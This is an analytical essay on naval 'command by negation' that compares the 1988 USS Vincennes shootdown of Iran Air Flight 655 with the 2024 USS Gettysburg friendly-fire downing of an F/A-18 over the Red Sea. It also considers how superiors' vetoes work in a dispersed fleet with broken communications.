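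### Seven minutes

The airliner took off at 06:47, during this fight. Like all airliners, it had a transponder that answered radar interrogations with a code, a system the military calls identification friend or foe (IFF). Civil and military aircraft can both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III, code 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit.

The table follows the U.S. Department of Defense's published timeline. Distances from the cruiser are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

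| Time (GMT) | What the cruiser's computers recorded | What the crew did and reported | What the admiral had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles, Mode III only | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; some recall talk of an F-14 | No report in the timeline |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles and 4,000 feet, climbing | First warning, on the military distress frequency | No report in the timeline |
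| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator announces Mode II and a possible F-14 | Lustig's report of an inbound F-14 that has ignored a challenge |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | Lustig states the intention to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out "possible COMAIR" | Lustig's message; Less agrees but orders a warning first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire and has the crew point a fire-control radar at the aircraft | No further exchange in the timeline |
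| 06:53 | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet | An operator begins reporting a falling altitude | No further exchange in the timeline |
| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the firing key | At 07:19, a report that the cruiser has shot down an F-14 |

The F-14 label probably came from an aircraft parked on the ground. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas. He read transponder replies on a separate device, which covered a fixed area that he had to move by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft at the airfield could have sent the reply in Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence connected with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced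 the code, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens.

Crowe reviewed the evidence and found that Rogers had received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed the air picture over the ship's internal circuit, began reporting a descent that no screen showed. These reports came after Less had agreed, only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. His agreement rested on the F-14 label and the inbound course.

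An officer standing behind Rogers doubted the label. He saw the track rising slowly, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", the Navy's shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. This happened in the same minute as Lustig's request. Admiral Less received the crew's conclusion, but nothing in the published record suggests that anyone told him about the officer's doubt.

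### What the admiral's agreement was worth

Fogarty listed the indicators that Less considered. The cruiser had identified the aircraft as an F-14 and said it was inbound, and Less had told the cruiser to warn it. The admiral's instruction changed little, because the crew had been sending warnings since 06:49.

The warnings may even have strengthened the mistake, because the pilot's silence counted against him. He was busy with his climb and two air traffic controllers, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Several messages addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "unidentified aircraft", which an airline captain would not necessarily have taken to mean him. The inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, found that only one challenge clearly singled out the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran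 Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. *Sides* sent that challenge about 40 seconds before the launch.

A second opinion reduces error only if the second person can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose a cruiser's crew mislabels one aircraft in a hundred, and an admiral with a separate radar picture would catch nine in ten of those mistakes. The error rate would fall to one in a thousand. If the admiral had only the crew's label, it would stay at one in a hundred. Less could still have brought experience or a cooler head, and his question about the gunboats shows he was willing to probe, but at 06:51 he had only the facts Lustig had given him.

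The airliner's speed left enough time for an admiral to veto the attack without rushing. At its recorded speed, the airliner took about 80 seconds to cover the 8 miles between its position at Lustig's message and the announced firing point. Rogers then waited until it was 10 miles away, which extended the veto window to nearly three minutes.

Less did have one independent source, the airline schedules, which were in the operations office aboard *Coronado* but not plotted in the room where he was sitting. They listed Flight 655 as leaving the same airfield at 06:20 on Tuesdays and Sundays. 3 July was a Sunday, so the airliner was due out 27 minutes before this aircraft appeared. Checking the schedules would not have proved that the aircraft was Flight 655, but it would have given him a reason to ask again.

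According to *The Fog of War*, an official history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, a sailor aboard the cruiser looked for a scheduled flight and found none, partly because the control room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

The errors persisted after the shootdown. Less's headquarters confirmed the "kill" of an F-14 to its superiors, and Crowe's first public account described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the airline corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted that account with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was slower, climbing, and inside the corridor. Officials in Washington had hours to examine the report but still repeated it because it had come up the same chain of command.

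### A veto, an approval, or both

Lustig's message combined a statement of intent with a request for approval. He stated what the ship would do unless the aircraft turned away, much as a captain does in a UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed") message. He also asked whether the admiral concurred, which General George Crist, the head of Central Command, described as a request for permission to engage.

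Rogers did not need permission to fire. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* in May 1987, Washington revised the rules of engagement. A captain's primary responsibility under the new rules was to defend his own ship, and Crowe wrote that captains need not wait for someone to shoot at them first. If the radio had failed at 06:51, Rogers could have fired anyway. Command by negation works this way, though here his authority came as much from a captain's right of self-defense as from the force-wide air-defense post. When the U.S. Naval Institute's writer asked why he had sought permission to fire on the gunboats, Rogers said his training had ingrained the habit of asking "the boss".

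So the doctrine left the decision with Rogers, but by habit it became a request to Less. Less approved it with a condition, which a superior may do under either system. An admiral may forbid a warfare commander an action, but a captain who believes a fighter is about to attack also has a duty to defend his crew. The published parts of the rules don't settle which would have prevailed if Less had refused.

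The request also had a drawback, because a superior who has already approved may think the matter closed, while one who has only a veto has a reason to keep listening until the missile is launched. Less gave his answer once, when the aircraft was 28 miles away. After that, an officer suggested it was an airliner, Rogers held fire past his own firing point, and the altitude reports changed. The published timeline shows no further word to the admiral about any of this.

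Rogers does not seem to have treated the answer as an order. He let the aircraft come 10 miles past his announced line because his crew had picked up none of the radar signals an F-14 normally gives off. Fogarty counted this restraint in Rogers's favor.

### The frigate that had the same picture

*Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, and her captain, Commander David Carlson, saw nearly the same data over Link 11. His crew told him that *Vincennes* had designated the contact an F-14. Carlson looked at its altitude and speed, asked whether it was emitting any radar signals, and ordered his crew to point the ship's fire-control radar at it. Iranian fighters usually turned for home when that happened, but this aircraft did not.

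He nevertheless judged it no threat. It was climbing and slow, it gave off no radar signals, it was inside his missile range, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. It was also going to pass his frigate at a distance but fly almost straight over the cruiser, so its track looked less alarming from *Sides*. Carlson doubted that the aircraft would attack, but he still thought it was an F-14, because *Vincennes* had sent him that label over the same network that gave him the rest of his picture.

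Carlson then heard *Vincennes* announce that it would fire at 20 miles. By his account to the U.S. Naval Institute, he asked aloud what Rogers was doing, went through the evidence again, and concluded, "He must know something I don't know." *Vincennes* was an Aegis cruiser, with the Navy's best air-defense radar and computers, and had intelligence specialists aboard. Carlson's deference seemed reasonable, but it meant he relied on the cruiser's reputation in place of evidence he could see was missing.

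Some of Carlson's own sailors had better evidence. They had read the civil code and taken the contact for a "haj" flight, as ships' crews often called this service because it carried pilgrims. One of them told Fogarty's team that he and a shipmate had reported it to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of it only when the missiles were already in flight. On *Sides*, as between the cruiser and the flagship, the people with the data did not get it to the person who could act on it.

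Carlson wrote about this in the magazine *Proceedings* in September 1989, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quoted him at length. He wrote that he had wondered aloud in disbelief but "did not think to push for a reevaluation of IFF". That modest request would have sent the cruiser's crew back to the transponder readings, where their computers held only the civil code.

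Command by negation did not help Carlson object, because it gives a neighboring captain no part in the exchange between a commander and his superior. Carlson was also junior to Rogers in rank. At 06:51, the minute Lustig announced the intention to fire, the surface commander put *Sides* under Rogers's tactical control, so Carlson now worked for the officer he doubted. He could still have spoken on the radio, but the admiral had just agreed over the same net, and Carlson had no way of knowing that the admiral had seen less than he had.

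A month earlier, a captain of *Sides* had successfully objected to an order from Rogers. On 2 June an Iranian frigate was searching a merchant ship when Rogers ordered *Sides* to fall in about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Captain Robert Hattan, then commanding *Sides*, protested on the radio that this would inflame the situation. The headquarters in Bahrain agreed, took *Sides* away from Rogers's control and told the cruiser to stand off and watch. Carlson, who had come aboard to relieve Hattan, saw it happen. Rogers's memoir moved the incident to a later patrol and presented him as the cautious one, though he agreed in an interview that his date was wrong.

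On that earlier day, Less's headquarters successfully vetoed the cruiser's plan. The ships were moving slowly, and a second captain on the spot described the scene differently from Rogers. Neither was true at 06:51 on 3 July. Fogarty's published report does not mention the earlier episode, which had given the headquarters some reason to examine reports from *Vincennes* more closely.

### Errors aboard the cruiser

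Most of the errors on *Vincennes* would have happened under any scheme of command. The crew were fighting boats at close range when the forward gun jammed, and the ship's hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear threw books and loose equipment across the control room. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. Navy medical officers who joined the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are already sure what is happening misread data that contradicts it. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might simply have confused the aircraft's falling range with its altitude.

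Under the rules of engagement, an unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas was "assumed enemy" from its first minute, and an attacker could also have used the civil code, climbed, or flown in an airline corridor. Crowe therefore argued that the errors mattered little, because without the F-14 label the crew would still have been tracking an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed", meaning evidence that the plane was harmless (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*).

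The other two reviewers thought the errors mattered more. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on his computers, and Crist thought Lustig's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Carlson's judgment lends their view some support, since he too believed the aircraft was an F-14 and still saw no reason to shoot, though his ship was not in its path.

Crist used the phrase "command by negation" for Rogers's way of running his own control room. Rogers usually did not read the console in front of him, but listened to his officers and intervened when necessary. The large screens before him could not display altitude. Lustig took the petty officer's reports as fact, though his own console showed the aircraft climbing. Lustig reported to both Rogers and Less, and each man relied on the one below him. The petty officer and Lustig could have seen the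 airliner's true altitude at any time.

Rogers moved Lustig to the seat for the force's air defense, which also left the ship's own air-defense post to an officer who had not finished qualifying. Crist thought this removed a check on the petty officer's reports, and Fogarty found that the job of talking to the admiral had made Lustig less able to assess the aircraft himself. This part of the failure does belong to composite warfare, because the duty to keep the superior informed fell on the person aboard *Vincennes* best able to notice that the information was wrong.

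### The verdicts

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Less had been correct to concur, given the information available to him and his confidence in Rogers and the cruiser. By that standard, a superior with only one source of information could hardly be wrong to agree with it. Fogarty also held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly low and close to a battle, while Crowe held Iran principally responsible.

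The reviewers proposed to censure only Lustig. Crist issued a private letter faulting him for passing on unverified information. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter because publicity meant it could no longer be private and because he saw no culpability. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed on 19 August 1988.

The international inquiry confirmed most of the facts but largely avoided assigning blame. Its investigators found that the flight had the profile of a commercial aircraft and that *Vincennes* could not hear the airliner's communications with air traffic control. The *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) record that the pilots were qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly. Iran asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the shootdown and recognize it as an international crime. According to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation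 Organization* (1992), the council's resolution of March 1989 instead deplored an "accidental destruction" resulting from events and errors in identification.

American critics objected mainly to Fogarty's focus on the last few minutes, when Rogers had little time. The U.S. Naval Institute's article argues that Rogers had caused the shortage of time himself by charging toward the gunboats for half an hour. The cruiser crossed into Iranian territorial waters at about 06:40, a fact missing from the unclassified report. Rogers denied the crossing for years, but Crowe conceded in 1992 that the ship's own data showed it. Crowe defended the entry as lawful innocent passage and rejected the charge of a cover-up. The critics' objection seems sound but limited. A slower approach would have left the crew with fewer things to watch when the airliner took off, but it would not have corrected the transponder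 reading.

Carlson complained that his own ship had held enough information to prevent the shootdown and that the investigators never pursued this. He suspected that they avoided it because blaming him for staying silent would have meant blaming Rogers for firing and Less for agreeing. Nobody has produced evidence of such reasoning, and Carlson was defending his own conduct as well as attacking Rogers's. Still, the gap he pointed to is real. Fogarty's published recommendations cover screen displays, transponder equipment, airline routes and the duties of the officer in Lustig's seat, but none of them would have given the admiral a data link.

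## USS Gettysburg, 2024: the air defense commander fires on friendly aircraft

In 1988 Rear Admiral Less had no usable data link and knew only what the crew of *Vincennes* told him, but by 2024 the staff of a US carrier strike group could follow an air battle on their own screens. In the early hours of 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy fighters over the Red Sea. An officer on the admiral's staff saw friendly markings on one of the targets within about a minute, but almost five minutes passed before the officer keeping watch for the admiral gave an order to stop. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed close behind a second Super Hornet.

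The *Gettysburg* was escorting the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Her captain, Justin Hodges, was the strike group's air and missile defense commander (AMDC), and the group worked under command by negation. A team under Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who led a different strike group, investigated the shootdown, and the Navy released its 152-page report on 4 December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote the report at length. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by a wing commander in the Indian Air Force, uses it to reconstruct the evening.

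### A plan the air defense commander had not approved

The *Truman* group was in the Red Sea to protect shipping from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed rebels who control much of Yemen. On 21 December it launched its first strike on them. The carrier's air wing wrote that night's air defense plan. According to Air Force Times, Hodges had not fully approved the plan, and some units involved had never received it.

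Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the air and missile defense commander's staff attending the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed briefing slides, which left out the fighters' defensive patrols, the zones where both fighters and ships' missiles would engage targets, and the ranges at which one would hand targets to the other. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the investigators wrote that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the strike's timing, how the aircraft would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

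Shukla blames part of this on how the group divided the work. An air warfare commander aboard the carrier controlled the fighters on defensive patrol, while Hodges controlled the ships' missiles, so the two had to coordinate to keep the missiles from hitting the fighters. Command by negation offers little help with that coordination because it governs only how each commander deals with the admiral.

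The following times are GMT, three hours behind the Red Sea. At 18:15 the *Gettysburg* reported losing Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities. The strike aircraft took off two minutes later. At 18:21 the crew of an E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar plane, reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away and sent fighters to intercept them. The Houthis had responded sooner than the Americans expected. Shortly after 20:00 the strike aircraft had released their weapons and the Hawkeye's crew were tracking eight more threats, so the group reassigned some of the returning jets and tankers to air defense. Hodges told investigators that the reassignment "surprised" him and that he called up his chain of command to voice concern.

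Link 16 came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shootdown, so this long outage did not itself hide the two fighters. But the link was down while the group changed its plan, when the cruiser's crew most needed to see which aircraft now had which job. The ship had been having shorter outages for weeks.

By 21:51 all the strike aircraft had landed, but two fighter patrols, some tankers and the Hawkeye were still flying. The cruiser's watch team came to believe that every friendly aircraft was back aboard the carrier. They may have mistaken the end of the strike for the end of all flying, which would have been easier for people who had never seen the full plan.

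### The last two minutes

Shortly before 23:23, a new watch team took over in the cruiser's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The team did not know the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Until shortly before the engagement, the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage to protect a helicopter landing on the cruiser. The Hawkeye's radar was also faulty.

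At 23:23 the crew detected two incoming tracks. Both were Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first had been working as a tanker and had recently refueled the second. They appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the watch team took them for antiship cruise missiles. The ship's antiair officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, took part in the decision with Hodges, who decided to engage in self-defense.

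In Shukla's timeline, the crew announced the engagement and fired an SM-2 antiaircraft missile at 23:24. About 40 seconds later they fired a second one at the trailing aircraft. Air Force Times puts both shots later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

The first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Most antiship cruise missiles fly much faster, and they often fly just above the waves, though some cruise high before they descend. The jet's behavior, like the airliner's in 1988, gave the crew reasons to doubt the label. The investigators wrote that the watch team should have recognized the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points."

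The jet's crew had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for landing. They watched the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. When it changed course toward them, they ejected. The crew of the second jet, five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners and maneuvered, and the crew felt the aircraft shake as the missile went past. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

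It is unclear whether anyone on the cruiser stopped the second missile. AP reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reported that it deactivated. The jet's crew told investigators that they saw its motor burn out and that it passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The press and crew accounts could both be true. In their last seconds of flight, most versions of the SM-2 home on the reflection of a radar beam from the ship, so a crew can in principle make the missile miss by turning the beam away. American air defense crews also have an order for this, "hold fire," which tells them to stop missiles already in the air if they can. "Cease fire" lets those missiles continue.

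### Who could have said no

The cruiser announced, "XW this is G, engaging track GB121 with birds, over". "Birds" are missiles. In the Gulf in 1988, the admiral's call sign was "Golf Bravo" and the antiair commander's was "Golf Whiskey". If the *Truman* group used the same pattern, "XW" was the air defense commander, a post held by the cruiser's own captain. In that case, the crew formally addressed the call to the officer who had just decided to fire, though others on the circuit could hear it.

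The ship fired the first missile in the same minute as the announcement, so nobody outside it had a realistic chance to stop the shot. The second missile followed about 40 seconds later. A very quick superior might get an order back within 25 seconds of receiving a report, so a veto of the second shot was possible, but only from someone who already suspected that the tracks were American.

The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That is a lot to expect of someone hearing one routine-sounding report during an air attack. Still, the admiral's staff had a source of information other than the cruiser, which Less had lacked. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the color for friendly forces, where the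 cruiser's crew had reported a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

A staff officer called the battle watch captain monitors the battle on the admiral's behalf. The investigators wrote that this officer "did not negate an engagement" for almost five minutes after the first report, and did not order the cruiser to break off, hold fire or cease fire. During that time, information about a possible friendly fire incident was spreading through the staff. Even the unhurried chain of report, decision and order would have taken only 165 seconds, leaving two minutes to spare. The order would have come too late for the second jet but might have helped the third, or any other aircraft waiting to land. If the cruiser did stop its second missile, it did so without an order from the battle watch captain.

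Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superiors are obligated to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the veto as an authority that the superior keeps. Martin describes it as a duty, which fits the investigators' finding better. An officer who only has the power to object can excuse silence by saying that the subordinate was entitled to act.

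Some people on the carrier knew that the aircraft were friendly before Gettysburg launched its first missile. The approach controllers had the leading jet on their frequency. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a woman aboard the carrier said on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent or forceful enough to get through the noise. Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its report and relied on people he did not name, so his details are less certain. But TWZ found in the report that calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard". It does not identify the callers, and some may have been on other ships.

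Eyer also writes that two sailors aboard the cruiser correctly identified the jet as friendly. One received a valid reply from it in Mode 5, an encrypted IFF mode that only friendly aircraft can answer. The crew then reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, lost the track, and labeled it a "Vampire", an incoming missile, when it reappeared. The other sailor recognized the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button. The message got stuck in the ship's computers because of a software fault that, Eyer says, the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021.

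### The hours and days before

If the admiral and his staff had known the state of the ship, they would have had much longer than 40 seconds to limit the damage. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day. Five more occurred in the last five hours before it happened. The crew reset the equipment each time and did not report the failures up the chain of command, although the group's standing orders called for fully working IFF.

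Shukla argues from this that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see the battlefield clearly. With known faults in IFF and the data links, he thinks the group needed tighter procedural control. His argument is persuasive, but the admiral could not tighten control in response to a fault that nobody had reported to him. The duty to keep the superior informed "of the situation" surely includes reporting that a ship may no longer be able to identify friendly aircraft. Because the crew did not report this, the admiral had no reason to use his veto.

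The staff did know that Link 16 had been down for three hours. Hodges had also called to tell them he was worried about the reassigned jets, and his call was an objection from a subordinate. The last strike aircraft landed an hour and a half before the shootdown, and the cruiser's crew were unsure whether the Houthi attack was over. According to Eyer, the ships were under orders to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly, which corresponds to "weapons free". In that hour and a half, the admiral could have ordered "weapons tight" or had the carrier's staff read the cruiser a list of the aircraft still flying.

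The list would probably have been better protection than a stricter weapons control status. The crew believed they had identified a hostile missile, so "weapons tight" would not have stopped them, and even "weapons hold" permits firing in self-defense.

### Objection from below

In the Navy, "forceful backup" means that a sailor who sees a mistake developing must say so clearly to someone who can act, and keep saying it until that person responds. The investigators found that watchstanders across the whole strike group, not only on the cruiser, "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not give formal forceful backup that night, although the Navy had trained and certified them to do it.

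The admiral can overrule the captain, but the veto arrives late, if at all. The people closest to the information can object at once, and they need no radio if they are in the same room as the captain. But a petty officer cannot order a captain to stop, so the objection works only if the captain hears it and takes it seriously.

Both sailors in Eyer's account had passed on what they knew, or thought they had. Entering an identification by pressing a button adds one more item to a system that already contains hundreds, and somebody has to notice that it contradicts what the captain is about to do. Saying "that's a Hornet, don't shoot" makes the contradiction plain. Commander Carlson of the frigate *Sides* had the same problem in 1988, when he wondered aloud about *Vincennes* but did not call the cruiser.

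An objection also carries a risk when the target really is a missile. A captain who pauses for every doubt will sometimes pause too long, and a crew that raises too many doubts will teach the captain to ignore them. A few seconds' pause is acceptable against a target two minutes away but may not be against a supersonic missile that has just crossed the horizon. The captain and crew need enough practice to know which doubts are worth raising.

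U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes of the incident: too few chances for the cruiser and the group to train together, lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and lack of cohesion across the group. The lack of joint training probably made the other two worse. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group before the deployment but cut it to two days because the East Coast did not have enough refueling ships. A strike group official told the investigators that the group "never got the chance to say 'that does not work'" and try something else.

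The ships then spent much of the deployment apart. During the first three months, the *Gettysburg* was with the group on 23 percent of the days when the carrier's aircraft flew. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the two ships operated together for seven days. The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December and the cruiser on 18 December, so Hodges had been defending the group there for three days when he fired. An officer on the carrier who doubted his decision would have had to interrupt a captain whose watch team the staff hardly knew.

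### The judgment on the captain

The investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the "totality of information available" to him, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports. They also wrote that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, that he had low situational awareness, and that his team had been unable to help him regain it.

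In 1988 Rear Admiral Fogarty had judged Captain Rogers on what the crew of *Vincennes* had told him, and reached nearly the opposite verdict. Hakimzadeh's team counted information that was available aboard the ship whether or not it had reached the captain, and added that Hodges had been able to understand and mitigate the faults in his equipment and watch team. This stricter standard seems better for a warfare commander, since it makes him responsible for the reports he receives as well as for what he does with them. But under it, one person also has to answer for a failure that, in the investigators' words, action "at multiple levels" could have prevented.

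Sources disagree about how much the equipment contributed. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also listed the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Eyer put more weight on software, claiming that the Navy had delivered the ship's Aegis programs with faults it had not disclosed to the crew, and that these faults delayed three kinds of message that could have identified the jet.

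A Navy official later confirmed part of this, telling reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". This supports Eyer's complaint about the software. But other ships had the same fault and did not shoot down an American aircraft, which suggests that the watch change, the missing plan and the lack of practice explain why the *Gettysburg* did.

### Whether a cruiser's captain should hold the job

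Enos (2016), a Navy lieutenant commander, argued in *Person or Platform*, a paper for the Naval War College, that the service was choosing its air defense commanders badly. He noted that the AMDC was the only warfare commander the Navy picked by ship. The Navy gave the job to cruiser captains because cruisers have the best equipment for it. The doctrine manual of the time recommended putting the AMDC aboard a capable ship but did not require that ship's captain to hold the post.

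The manual listed 30 unclassified functions for the AMDC, from planning air surveillance to exercising weapons release authority. A cruiser's captain had to perform them while running the ship. An instructor at the Surface Warfare Officers School told Enos that the course for future captains concentrated on subjects such as ship handling and engineering rather than tactics. Some captains therefore reached their cruisers with limited experience of air defense. Enos pointed out that a carrier's captain is not expected to serve as strike warfare commander as well. He wanted to give the AMDC job to officers who had spent most of their careers controlling air defense.

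Two captains Enos quoted saw it differently. Steve Coughlin held that an air defense commander has to work from a dedicated air defense ship. Jim Kilby agreed that the Navy's command methods had fallen behind its weapons but proposed more training and focus for the cruisers and their captains. Enos replied that this would treat only the symptom. By the time of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, Kilby was an admiral and the Navy's second most senior officer, and he publicly promised that the Navy would learn from it.

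The shootdown supports Enos's concern about giving the AMDC a ship to run. Landing a helicopter is a routine task for a ship, but on the *Gettysburg* it reduced the radar coverage of the officer defending the whole force. An AMDC without a ship to run might at least have asked the helicopter to wait. Enos also noted that air defense ideally takes two suitable ships, alternating every 12 hours, but the shrinking cruiser fleet left one cruiser for each carrier group. The investigators listed fatigue as a possible factor, according to Business Insider.

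However, a specialist AMDC aboard the carrier might not have prevented the shots. Hodges fired in self-defense, and the captain of a warship keeps that right whoever commands the force's air defense. Under the new arrangement, a second commander between the cruiser and the admiral, close to the approach controllers, could also have vetoed the shots, but he would have had the same 40 seconds to do it. The investigators also criticized the watch teams' proficiency and the lack of joint training more than Hodges's schooling, so Kilby's remedy might have helped as much as Enos's.

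### The rest of the Red Sea campaign

The *Gettysburg* shootdown was a rare failure in a long campaign. A chart in the investigators' report shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage US Navy forces since October 2023, and a Navy official said that more than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the fighting. By the time Breaking Defense published *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025), carrier strike groups had shot down hundreds of drones and missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Navy shoots down its own fighter jet amid fresh airstrikes* reported that Houthi fire had given sailors "just seconds" to make decisions.

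These figures are good evidence that delegated air defense can stop attacks. If each ship had needed an admiral's approval for each shot, some of the missiles would probably have arrived before it was given. But the figures count correct shots at real threats, and the danger on 22 December came from a different decision. Every time a carrier's aircraft return, the escorts' crews have to decide not to shoot at them. They must have done this correctly thousands of times during the campaign, so the error rate was very low. The figures don't show how often a superior's veto helped keep it low, or whether the identification systems alone were responsible.

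Before firing on friendly aircraft that night, the *Truman* group had shot down two antiship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. If that count is complete, two of the six targets the group engaged were its own aircraft. Six engagements are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how quickly the risk of firing on friendly aircraft can rise when a ship loses its means of identification during a missile attack.

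There had also been a warning in February 2024, when the crew of a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake. The uncrewed drone escaped because a fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it, not because anyone vetoed the shot.

### Accountability and repairs

Hodges left the *Gettysburg* on 30 January 2025, five and a half weeks after the shootdown. He had commanded the ship since February 2023, and the Navy said the change of command was on schedule, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025). Some later accounts say the Navy "relieved" him, a word sailors use for both routine handovers and dismissals. Eyer still thought Hodges's career was over.

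The Navy said that it had taken action against the people involved but blacked out their names and any punishments. A senior official told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Navy disciplined the battle watch captain for staying silent, or only people aboard the ship that fired. This matters for command by negation because officers will learn from the answer whether failing to use a veto carries a penalty. Investigators said personal accounts of the shootdown had leaked because aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be answering for it or acting to prevent another.

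After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system, including the IFF problem, and began 15 combat training initiatives. It set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to carry lessons from accidents into later training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of commands. Shukla adds that the strike group sharply reduced its flying and adopted more restrictive air defense procedures, which lowered the chance of a mistake but made the force somewhat slower.

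Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted part of the blame when he endorsed the report. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group's equipment and proficiency. He thought a better assessment would have led his staff to question more and to back up the group more effectively. Wikoff was two levels above the captain who fired and had weeks to act, far longer than anyone else who might have prevented the shootdown.

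## Whether a veto suits a dispersed fleet with broken communications

The *Truman* group's staff could hear the *Gettysburg* on the radio when it opened fire but failed to stop it in time. The Navy now plans for a war in which a staff may be unable to hear its ships. The most likely opponent is China, whose forces would try to jam radios, disable satellites and find American ships by their transmissions.

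The Navy plans to spread its fleet out. Kikuchi (2024), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, traces the idea to a 2015 article in *Proceedings* by Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden and two colleagues, who proposed sending small groups of warships away from the carriers to hunt enemy ships. In 2018 the Navy extended the idea to the whole fleet as Distributed Maritime Operations. Ships stay far apart to make it harder for an enemy to find and hit them together, then fire long-range missiles at the same target from several directions.

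### What a missing reply means

Command by negation treats a superior's silence as consent, which makes sense only if the report arrived and an objection could have come back in time. Communications can fail in one direction and work in the other. A destroyer keeping radio silence can usually still receive, because listening doesn't reveal its position. The admiral can send it a general prohibition, such as no attacks north of a certain line, but cannot veto a particular attack that he doesn't know about. If the flagship is keeping silent, the admiral receives the reports and has to decide whether stopping a bad attack is worth revealing the carrier's position.

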